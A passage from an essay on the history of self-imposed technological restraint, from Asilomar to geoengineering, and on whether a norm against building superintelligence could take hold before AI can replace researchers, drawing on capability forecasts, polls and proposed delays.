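Scientists restrained themselves much faster over recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have joined from different organisms. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, described a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack, who was teaching a summer course she was taking, telephoned Berg and urged him to stop. Berg at first saw no real danger, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

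In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked for a worldwide pause on the riskiest experiments. Some scientists disagreed, but everyone complied, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015). In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned into guidelines the following year. The riskiest permitted work required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Congress passed none of the laws its members proposed, but the NIH funded the great majority of the research and could withhold that money, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

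In this case, the restraint came from agreement within the profession, motivated by money and fear of outside control. Grace finds that many participants wanted to keep the government from regulating them, and that a lawyer's talk about liability on the last evening frightened them into agreeing on recommendations the next day.

Scientists sacrificed little, since the pause lasted seven months and they expected to resume. In a foreword to the memoir of Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, the ethicist LeRoy Walters estimates that the pause and the rules together set research back by two or three years at most. Grace cautions that the scientists' compliance when the sacrifice was this small is little evidence of whether they would have given up the field for good.

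The prospect of greater financial gain tempted researchers almost at once. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, on behalf of two scientists who had both signed the call for that pause. One of them, Herbert Boyer, helped found Genentech in 1976, and several laboratories began racing to clone the insulin gene. Early in 1977, a researcher in one of these laboratories, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory discovered the breach in early February and kept working with the results, which it later destroyed. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists it seemed almost fashionable not to know the rules. Genentech avoided the rules lawfully by building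 an artificial gene that they did not cover.

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in late 1978, and by about 1982 little central oversight remained. By then, some of the Asilomar organizers had proposed making the remaining mandatory rules voluntary. Experience had shown that the research was fairly safe, so this was not norm erosion in the usual sense. But the restraint was relaxed so soon that hardly anyone had time to internalize it. Scientists may have internalized better laboratory habits, which Berg later counted among Asilomar's main achievements. Grace reports that several scientists tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were fine.

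### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants will inherit. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe called for limits in 1982, and Germany criminalized both the practice and human cloning in 1990, more than twenty years before anyone had a practical tool for such editing. The law came before the technology because the objections concerned what people should do to their children, so legislators did not need to know the method.

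The gene-editing tool CRISPR arrived in 2012 and 2013, and scientists, including Berg, called for restraint in 2015. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The experiment broke Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, counts the case as a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers knew about the experiment and did not stop it. Almost all scientists shunned him afterwards, so most of them treated the act as a serious violation.

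Their agreement then weakened. When a group of scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists objected that it was unnecessary and unhelpful. Reports from the American and British academies in 2020 and from the World Health Organization in 2021 set out conditions for going ahead instead of recommending a moratorium outright. About 75 countries had prohibited the practice by 2020, but in 2025 an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether it could be made safe.

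People refrain from editing embryos in large part because it is still dangerous, and that reason will disappear if the technique improves. The same is true of reproductive cloning. Governments moved to ban it within a year of the announcement of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has proved the existence of a cloned child since. However, few people want one, and cloned animals often die young or in the womb, so obeying the ban has required little sacrifice, and there is little evidence that anyone has internalized it.

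### Technologies left unpursued

The research group AI Impacts has looked for more cases in which people turned down a valuable technology because it might harm others. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that the group has investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who mainly held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet deliberately) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups |
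| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Voters, governments and regulators |
| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers, for COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

Geoengineering is the only one of the three cases in which a small expert community mostly restrained itself. The usual proposal is to spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that before 2006 a taboo discouraged scientists from even publishing on geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. The taboo also held back deployment, because governments would not act without experiments and scientists would not do them.

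Nobody could have collected most of the enormous sums that seem to be at stake. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, or 0.1% to 1% of the benefit to the world. An oil company would gain little or nothing after the backlash, and a coastal city could build sea walls for a similar price or less. Pfizer would not have received the value of the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He puts the temptation between $10 billion and $1 trillion, a range too wide to support a firm conclusion.

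Ten billion dollars a year is still a large sum to forgo, so the cases show that scientists can hold back a valuable technology at an early stage. They also show that a few people can undo that restraint. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an essay taking geoengineering seriously, and by 2009 more than 50 papers a year were appearing. Outdoor experiments remained blocked for longer, but in May 2025 a British government agency announced about £57 million for research that included some small outdoor experiments. As the climate warms, supporters increasingly present the technology as an emergency remedy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025).

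Scientists also restrain themselves less often than Asilomar's fame suggests. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases of private actors restraining a technology that seemed comparable to AI. It concludes that such efforts are more likely when the field is small, the risk is vivid and the government seems ready to step in. In one of the six, the physicist Leo Szilard tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to keep their nuclear fission research secret so that Germany would not learn from it, but a group in Paris published anyway.

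Events in 1975 allow a direct comparison between restraint by scientists and by states over related technology. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after Asilomar. Five Soviet scientists had joined the consensus at Asilomar, and their government had ratified the convention. Yet that government was also expanding a secret programme to make germs into better weapons, partly by genetic engineering. Agreement at Asilomar was quick because the organizers had excluded military uses, the question on which a powerful government had most to lose.

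### What made some cases fast

Scientists complied with the pause on recombinant DNA because it was brief, one agency paid for most of the work, and anyone who defied it would have faced colleagues who had given up the same experiments. Plantation owners in Cuba and Brazil were supposed to give up their supply of enslaved labour permanently. Breaking the rule became more attractive to them when others complied, because they stood to gain when competitors in the British colonies lost their supply. Compliance by others also makes conquest more attractive, since a neighbour that has disarmed is easier to invade. Gas is a partial exception because an enemy can retaliate with it, and that threat restrained Britain and Germany when a treaty alone might not have.

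A restraint therefore tends to spread quickly when the people who must observe it give up little by doing so, or when someone powerful imposes heavy penalties for breaking it. How dangerous the technology is seems to matter less. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research within three years, and it turned out to be fairly harmless, while people who had seen the effects of mustard gas kept using it for decades.

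Generational turnover does not clearly explain any of the five cases. It may have deepened the norm against slave trading after 1867, and it may be why few officers today would think of using gas. But in each case the main change in behaviour can be traced to a war, a navy, a law or a funding agency.

The five intervals in the table average about 27 years, but this average is nearly useless as a forecast. If broad adoption instead means the end of the slave trade in 1867, the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect in 1997 and the UN Charter of 1945, the average doubles to 54 years. Even with the original dates, and assuming the five were a random sample of restraints, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average would run from 3 to 51 years.

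The five cases are well-known restraints with rules that can be dated, not a random sample. AI Impacts likewise found the cases for its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by brainstorming and asking around for likely successes. The Hague conference that restricted gas in 1899 also banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. Governments let the ban lapse, renewed it in 1907 without several great powers, and were bombing cities from the air by 1914. That failed restraint, like temperance, is missing from the average. The cases are also not independent, since the First World War shaped the rules on both gas and conquest, and the scientists who called for restraint on genome editing in 2015 had Asilomar in mind. The cases are better evidence about what speeds up a restraint than about how long the next one will take.

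## Whether restraint on advanced AI could take hold in time

Biologists paused recombinant DNA research within three years of the first warning, while senior American officials took about forty-five years to start taking the non-use of nuclear weapons for granted. People who want restraint on advanced AI may have less than three years or more than forty, depending on whose forecast is right. Their chances also depend on what they want others to refrain from, who has to accept the restraint, and which AI capability it has to precede.

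### Restraint on what, by whom and before when

Campaigners mostly propose one of two restraints. The broader is a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best people at nearly all mental work. The narrower is a ban on letting AI improve itself unsupervised, meaning AI designing and training its successors without people checking the work. As far as outsiders know, no company can build a superintelligence yet, so every company already does what the broad ban would require. The narrow ban is harder to define because AI companies already use AI in their research and could hand over a little more of it each month. Nobody could say exactly when that research became unsupervised, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable.

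For either restraint to take hold, the leaders and researchers of a few companies would have to internalize it, and so would the officials who could stop them. If they had internalized the ban on superintelligence, nobody at a planning meeting would suggest building one, whereas if they were only complying, somebody would suggest it and a colleague would answer that it was illegal or that the backlash would be too severe.

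A norm of restraint probably has to take hold before superintelligence arrives, by roughly the time AI can replace a company's researchers. A company that wanted to break the norm today would need many skilled people to cooperate. Once AI can do the research by itself, a few executives could go ahead without them.

A norm of restraint also has to be unusually reliable. The American norm against torture recovered after about five years of violations, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might do irreversible harm. If six companies could build one, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 94%.

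Whether restraint holds depends most on the least worried company. Suppose its leaders value winning the race at 10 and count a catastrophe as a loss of 100. Going ahead will look worthwhile to them if they put the chance of catastrophe below one in eleven, however worried everyone else is. A norm that restrains only people who already expect disaster would not restrain those most likely to take the risk.

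### How fast capabilities are growing

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length means how long a human expert would take. METR gives each system more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that can be written as

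chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the horizon at 50% reliability, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, for example, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h.

A horizon of eight hours refers to tasks that take people eight hours, which the system typically finishes several times faster. It doesn't mean the system can do a day of anyone's job, because the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people timed on them were new to each project.

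In METR's original data, the time horizon of AI models, meaning the length of task they can finish as measured by how long it takes a person, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A working year is about fifty times longer, or between five and six doublings. Models would reach tasks of that length in mid-2028 at the recent pace and in early 2030 at the older one.

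The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. Most of the human times for METR's new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger, reworked METR's analysis to allow for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the projected date for reaching any given horizon by only about four months.

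It is less clear how far success on checkable tasks carries over to research, which requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are getting better at designing evaluations. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", and one is now borderline.

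### Forecasts that differ by twenty years

The slower forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. It defined this as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times what human labour costs. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

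Both medians are conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If it does, experts put the chance of arrival at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% around the late 2050s.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, expect something similar far sooner. On 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

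Their main evidence was a METR report on the AI company Anthropic, which estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

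| Basis | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's researchers | Probably 2027 |
| METR's trend at 3.6 months per doubling | Tasks of a working year | Mid-2028 |
| METR's trend at 7 months per doubling | Tasks of a working year | Early 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than most professionals in every desk job | 2047, if before 2100 |
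| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Some of the gap comes from definitions. A company could use a system in its own research before selling it, and the panel's milestone also doesn't count as reached until most panelists agree that it has been. But most of the disagreement is about how fast AI will improve.

The panel has already underestimated the pace of progress on one question. Its experts expected the best horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. This is a reason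 to trust the date of 2047 less than a superforecaster's usual record would suggest.

Forecasters who expect faster progress have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. They then erred the other way. Less than three months before the November forecast, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer. Such a large miss is reason for some suspicion when they use the model again, and the new evidence concerns a single company. However, others have moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

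Recent evidence favours the earlier dates, but it comes mostly from software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. A campaigner planning now would be unwise to assume either that they have until 2050 or that time will have run out by 2028.

### A norm that is still emerging

In Finnemore and Sikkink's three-stage model, restraint on advanced AI is still in the first stage, emergence. It has many norm entrepreneurs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter asking companies to pause the largest training runs for at least six months, but the companies did not pause. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and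 Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, but it has not become law.

One bill in one legislature is far from a tipping point. If the tipping point were a third of states, about 64 of the 193 members of the United Nations would have to adopt the norm. But counting states is less useful here than it was for women's suffrage, because most states have no advanced AI developers to restrain. A ban adopted by sixty governments but not by the United States and China would not cover the leading developers.

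American opinion is much further along than American law.

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.
- In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.
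- Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI in a study described that month by Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

None of this amounts to a taboo, because people who want a technology slowed are still weighing its benefits against its risks. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

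The public could still come to take a conditional norm for granted. Drug companies don't debate whether to test a new medicine before selling it, and people could treat safety tests for powerful AI the same way. Such a norm would need a test that most experts trusted. Otherwise it could weaken, as the agreement on heritable genome editing did when scientists began to disagree about when the technique would be safe enough to use.

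### Whether the young favour restraint

Cohort replacement would slowly strengthen a norm of restraint if young people supported it much more than their elders. But older people seem to be more concerned about AI. In August 2023, Pew Research Center found that 61% of Americans aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 42% of those aged 18 to 29. In a 2025 Pew survey, however, young adults were more likely than older people to expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming relationships. Neither question was about superintelligence, so the young might worry less about AI in general and still want to ban its most dangerous forms.

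The 19-point gap in concern between old and young hardly matters over the periods most forecasters consider. If the gap is entirely a cohort effect, one adult in sixty is replaced each year, and everyone keeps their present view, concern falls by 19/60 of a point a year, or about 1.6 points in five years. Even if the young were 30 points more concerned than the old, replacement would add only 2.5 points in that time. Any large change in public opinion before the early 2030s will have to come from people changing their minds.

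Young people who join AI companies matter most. These companies can hire people young, so those who formed their views around 2025 could be on staff by about 2030. But people who think it is wrong to build superintelligence are unlikely to apply. So even if a generation favours restraint, its members at these companies may not.

### Decades against years

In *Shaping New Norms for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the physicist Andrea Baronchelli gives the basic argument that restraint will come too late. He writes that AI develops much faster than norms usually form, which makes it hard to foresee what the norms should cover. Hasty rules can miss their target, as with Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle and stayed in force for 31 years. Baronchelli also thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear power, since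 it is mainly a private business, crosses borders easily and leaves few traces. He notes that OpenAI called for public oversight of the most powerful systems in May 2023, and two days later threatened to leave Europe if regulation there went too far.

The timing looks worse if the norm has to take hold through generational turnover. A child born in the month of the superintelligence statement will turn 18 in 2043 and might join an AI company in 2050. Even on the median expert's forecast, AI would become able to replace researchers at about the time the first ones to grow up with the norm started work.

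This argument is convincing about deep acceptance across a whole society, but it doesn't show that the people who build AI would need decades to adopt a norm of restraint. American officials were complying with the norm against using nuclear weapons within about fifteen years, before anyone had grown up with it. A norm can also precede the technology it restricts, as Germany's ban on heritable genome editing did.

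Baronchelli describes models and experiments in which several possible norms compete, perhaps for a long time, until chance gives one an edge and it takes over very quickly. Observers may see no early signal. Restraint on advanced AI could therefore take hold suddenly, but the process doesn't necessarily select the best norm. Companies could just as suddenly adopt the norm of building superintelligence and publishing a safety report about it.

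### Stigma as a short cut

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in May 2023 that moral stigma could restrain AI faster than formal regulation. In his account, AI would first cause visible harms. White-collar workers would lose their jobs and have the time and education to organize, sexual uses of AI would disgust people, and criminals would use it for violence. The public would then come to see AI research as evil and put pressure on four things that companies need.

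1. Researchers leave because friends and families are ashamed of them, and most have the skills to find well-paid work elsewhere.
2. Investors withdraw, as some already do from tobacco and weapons companies.
3. Suppliers of chips, office space and banking don't want the association.
4. Governments find it easier to pass and enforce laws against something the public already condemns.

Miller's mechanism fits what earlier cases suggest about quick change, because it doesn't require the public to grow up with the norm or the companies to believe in it. A few resignations could lead to many if, as in Granovetter's threshold model, people become willing to act once enough others have. The movement might need only a few million committed people. Miller expected it to take up to twenty years.

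Three and a half years later, Americans have largely turned against the companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Yet investors have so far kept funding them heavily, and Anthropic recently had what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster stock-market listing. This is evidence against the idea that public distrust quickly leads to a loss of funding. It isn't conclusive, because Kuran's work on hidden opinions suggests that a collapse in support would look sudden from outside.

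People may also stigmatize particular uses of AI instead of the development of advanced AI. In the same poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents. Anger about fake pornography or lost jobs could lead to bans on particular products while companies keep training more capable systems. Governments similarly restricted some of the pornography on the internet without banning the internet itself.

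Miller's case for using stigma to limit the supply of AI researchers has two further weaknesses. He notes that researchers in other stigmatized fields tend to be unusually thick-skinned, because the rest have left. If the same happened in AI, the most scrupulous people would leave first. And if AI can soon do the research itself, companies will no longer need the researchers whom stigma drives away, so stigma against working in AI would have to take effect before then. A stigma that discouraged investors and chip suppliers could be useful for longer, since even an automated laboratory needs money and computers.

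### Slow adoption and slow capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has more time than the faster forecasts imply. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. By November 2026, writing with Rishi Bommasani, they expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but still argued that the pace of human and organizational change would determine how quickly AI had its effects.

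Data from inside AI companies support part of this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. According to Faisal's summary, AI could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google at 80% reliability. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. When METR's latest results came out, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

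These figures are stronger evidence that restraint has years to take hold than that it has decades. Going from 16 minutes to a working week takes a little over seven doublings. AI will reach a working week at about the end of 2030 if the horizon for real work doubles every seven months, or around the start of 2034 if it doubles once a year. For the panel's median of 2050 to be right, growth would have to be slower still, or AI would have to face some obstacle that task length doesn't capture, such as a failure to acquire judgment.

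AI can improve quickly even if most institutions adopt it slowly, because a company doesn't have to wait for hospitals, banks or schools before it uses AI to build better AI. Slow adoption allows more time for norms to form against giving AI control of power grids or weapons, but it allows more time for norms against building superintelligence only if companies' own research is also slow to change.

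Slow adoption might even hinder the norm of restraint. Adults seem most likely to change their minds after experiences directly relevant to the question, and slow adoption gives them fewer of these. Meanwhile, the companies and industries that do adopt AI come to depend on it, so they would have to give up more if restraint came later.

### Nine combinations

The grid below counts from October 2025, the date of the superintelligence statement. Five years is about how long biologists took to get from the first warning about recombinant DNA to binding rules. Twenty years is somewhat longer than American leaders took to comply with the norm against using nuclear weapons, and forty-five is about how long senior officials took to internalize it. The columns give possible dates for AI that can replace a company's researchers. Each cell shows whether the norm would be early or late, and the assumption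 that result most depends on.

| Time to internalize | Capability in 2030 | Capability in 2040 | Capability in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years (2030) | Level: when the clock started | 10 years early: whether fast acceptance goes deep | 20 years early: whether the norm lasts |
| 20 years (2045) | 15 years late: whether compliance is enough | 5 years late: the capability forecast | 5 years early: the capability forecast |
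| 45 years (2070) | 40 years late: whose acceptance counts | 30 years late: whose acceptance counts | 20 years late: whose acceptance counts |

In the top-left cell, the norm would be about two and a half years ahead if the count starts with the pause letter of March 2023, but a little over a year behind if it starts in December 2026. The margins in the other two top-row cells look comfortable only if five years of campaigning can produce more than compliance and the norm then survives until someone is able to break it. Five European governments kept the land-mine ban for years, then left the treaty when they felt threatened.

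Every date in the bottom row is late, but the row is based on the assumption that the builders of AI are like the American officials of 1990, who had spent their careers under the nuclear norm. If a small group of researchers and executives can internalize a restraint faster than a whole government, the 45-year figure doesn't apply to them.

If the milestone in the panel's forecasts stands in for AI that can replace researchers, the forecasts give rough odds for each row. Interpolating between the experts' figures gives a norm that takes five years a better than 80% chance of arriving before such AI, one that takes twenty years about 70%, and one that takes forty-five years a little under 40%. The odds are much worse under Lifland and colleagues' forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, which is probably too soon for even the five-year norm.

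The grid treats the timing of the norm and the timing of the technology as independent, but even a partly accepted norm could slow the technology. Suppose the capability would otherwise arrive in 2040, but from 2030 some companies and governments comply well enough to halve the pace of progress. The remaining ten years of work would take twenty, and the capability would arrive in 2050. A norm that takes until 2045 to be internalized would then be in place five years before the capability instead of five years after it.

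## Whether the wait can be shortened or bridged

If people have to grow up with a restraint on advanced AI before they take it for granted, their acceptance will probably come too late. Some proposals would speed up acceptance, either by passing a law before most people believe in it or by concentrating on the few people who build AI. Others would make do without acceptance for a while, by slowing the technology down or by training restraint into the AI systems themselves.

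### Law before belief

A law can change what people think everyone else believes, whether or not it changes their own minds. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples could marry anywhere in the country. Before the ruling, they had more than 1,600 people read an article about the case, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Different versions of the article predicted different rulings. People who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought other Americans were more supportive of gay marriage, and became more supportive themselves.

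The real ruling had a smaller effect. Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March 2015 and late July, four weeks after the decision. People came to think that other Americans supported same-sex marriage more, but their own opinions didn't change, as the research team reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*

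Four weeks is a short time for people to change their minds. Acceptance of same-sex relationships was already rising by about 1.9 points a year. At that rate, it would have risen only about 0.7 points between March and late July, too little for a survey of this size to detect. The study is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in opinion, but it can't rule out a gradual change that began with the ruling.

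Over longer periods, the effect seems to depend on who made the law. Anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that legalized same-sex marriage themselves, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* Inverse reported that in the 15 states that had not done so before the federal ruling, bias had been falling but then rose. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspected that this backlash had since faded. States that chose to legalize may also have been about to change faster anyway, so the law may not explain all of the sharper drop in bias.

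Smoking bans are a more encouraging case. Ireland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and other indoor workplaces in March 2004. *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (Fong et al., 2006) reports interviews with Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again about nine months after it began. Their support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. The change was too fast for generational turnover to explain, and it occurred among the people the ban inconvenienced most.

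Irish smokers could see that an evening in a smoke-free pub was still pleasant. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't give anyone a comparable experience. If it worked, nobody would see the catastrophe it had prevented, but they would hear plenty about the medicines and profits it might have delayed. The ban could then fail as Prohibition did. The temperance movement got the United States to prohibit alcohol in 1920, but too few people came to believe in the ban, and the country repealed it in 1933.

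Still, a law might restrain AI companies without changing anyone's convictions. An executive who would gladly slow down alongside her competitors needs to expect that they will slow down too, and the 2015 ruling changed people's expectations about others. But she would want inspections as well as a law, because training a model is easier to hide than smoking in a pub.

### Delays measured in days

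Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in November 2026 that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

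The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Its other research continued, so the training run can use whatever the researchers learn before it starts.

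Waiting periods would achieve more. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The total exceeds 60 days because the company has to wait again for each new model, but the delay is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

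The AI Futures Project has also proposed a much longer slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The table compares these delays with a generation of thirty years, or about 11,000 days. Its last row assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2028, a year after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's researchers.

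| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Share of a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 0.02% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | 0.3% |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | 1% |
| Slowdown until 2040 | Superintelligence | 12 years | 40% |

The first three estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they could be wrong for the same reason. But even if they were ten times too low, a 60-day wait would gain about three and a half years. The slowdown to 2040 would allow more than enough time for binding rules like those biologists had within five years, and nearly as much time as American leaders took to comply with the norm against using nuclear weapons. It would not allow time for a new generation to grow up, since a child born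 on the day of Amodei's announcement would be 13 at the start of 2040.

A long delay also requires people to accept the norm to some extent already, though the delay is meant to give them time to accept it. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and then an international deal. Governments would have to agree to such a deal while the norm was still new. They could do so out of fear of each other, as with some arms treaties, but they would need a way to check compliance.

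The short delays could still help a norm to form. Lifland likes the 14-day wait partly because it gives a company practice in holding a model back. If Schelling's argument about nuclear weapons applies here, a company that has held models back several times may also find it harder to explain why it stopped doing so. That effect would matter more than the days gained, but one six-week delay is too little to establish a tradition.

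### The people who build AI

People who want restraint soon have reason to start with the staff of the leading AI companies, because there are few of them and many are already worried. In July 2026, 1,386 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. The signers, who include Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, both co-founders of OpenAI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development.

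The statement shows that many employees would like the option of slowing down, but the signers chose to take part, so it doesn't show what most employees think. It also mentions the intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. People in that position may act quickly once they expect others to join them, as Chinese families did when they pledged to stop binding their daughters' feet. But those families promised to change their own behaviour, whereas the AI employees asked a government to act and didn't promise to refuse any work.

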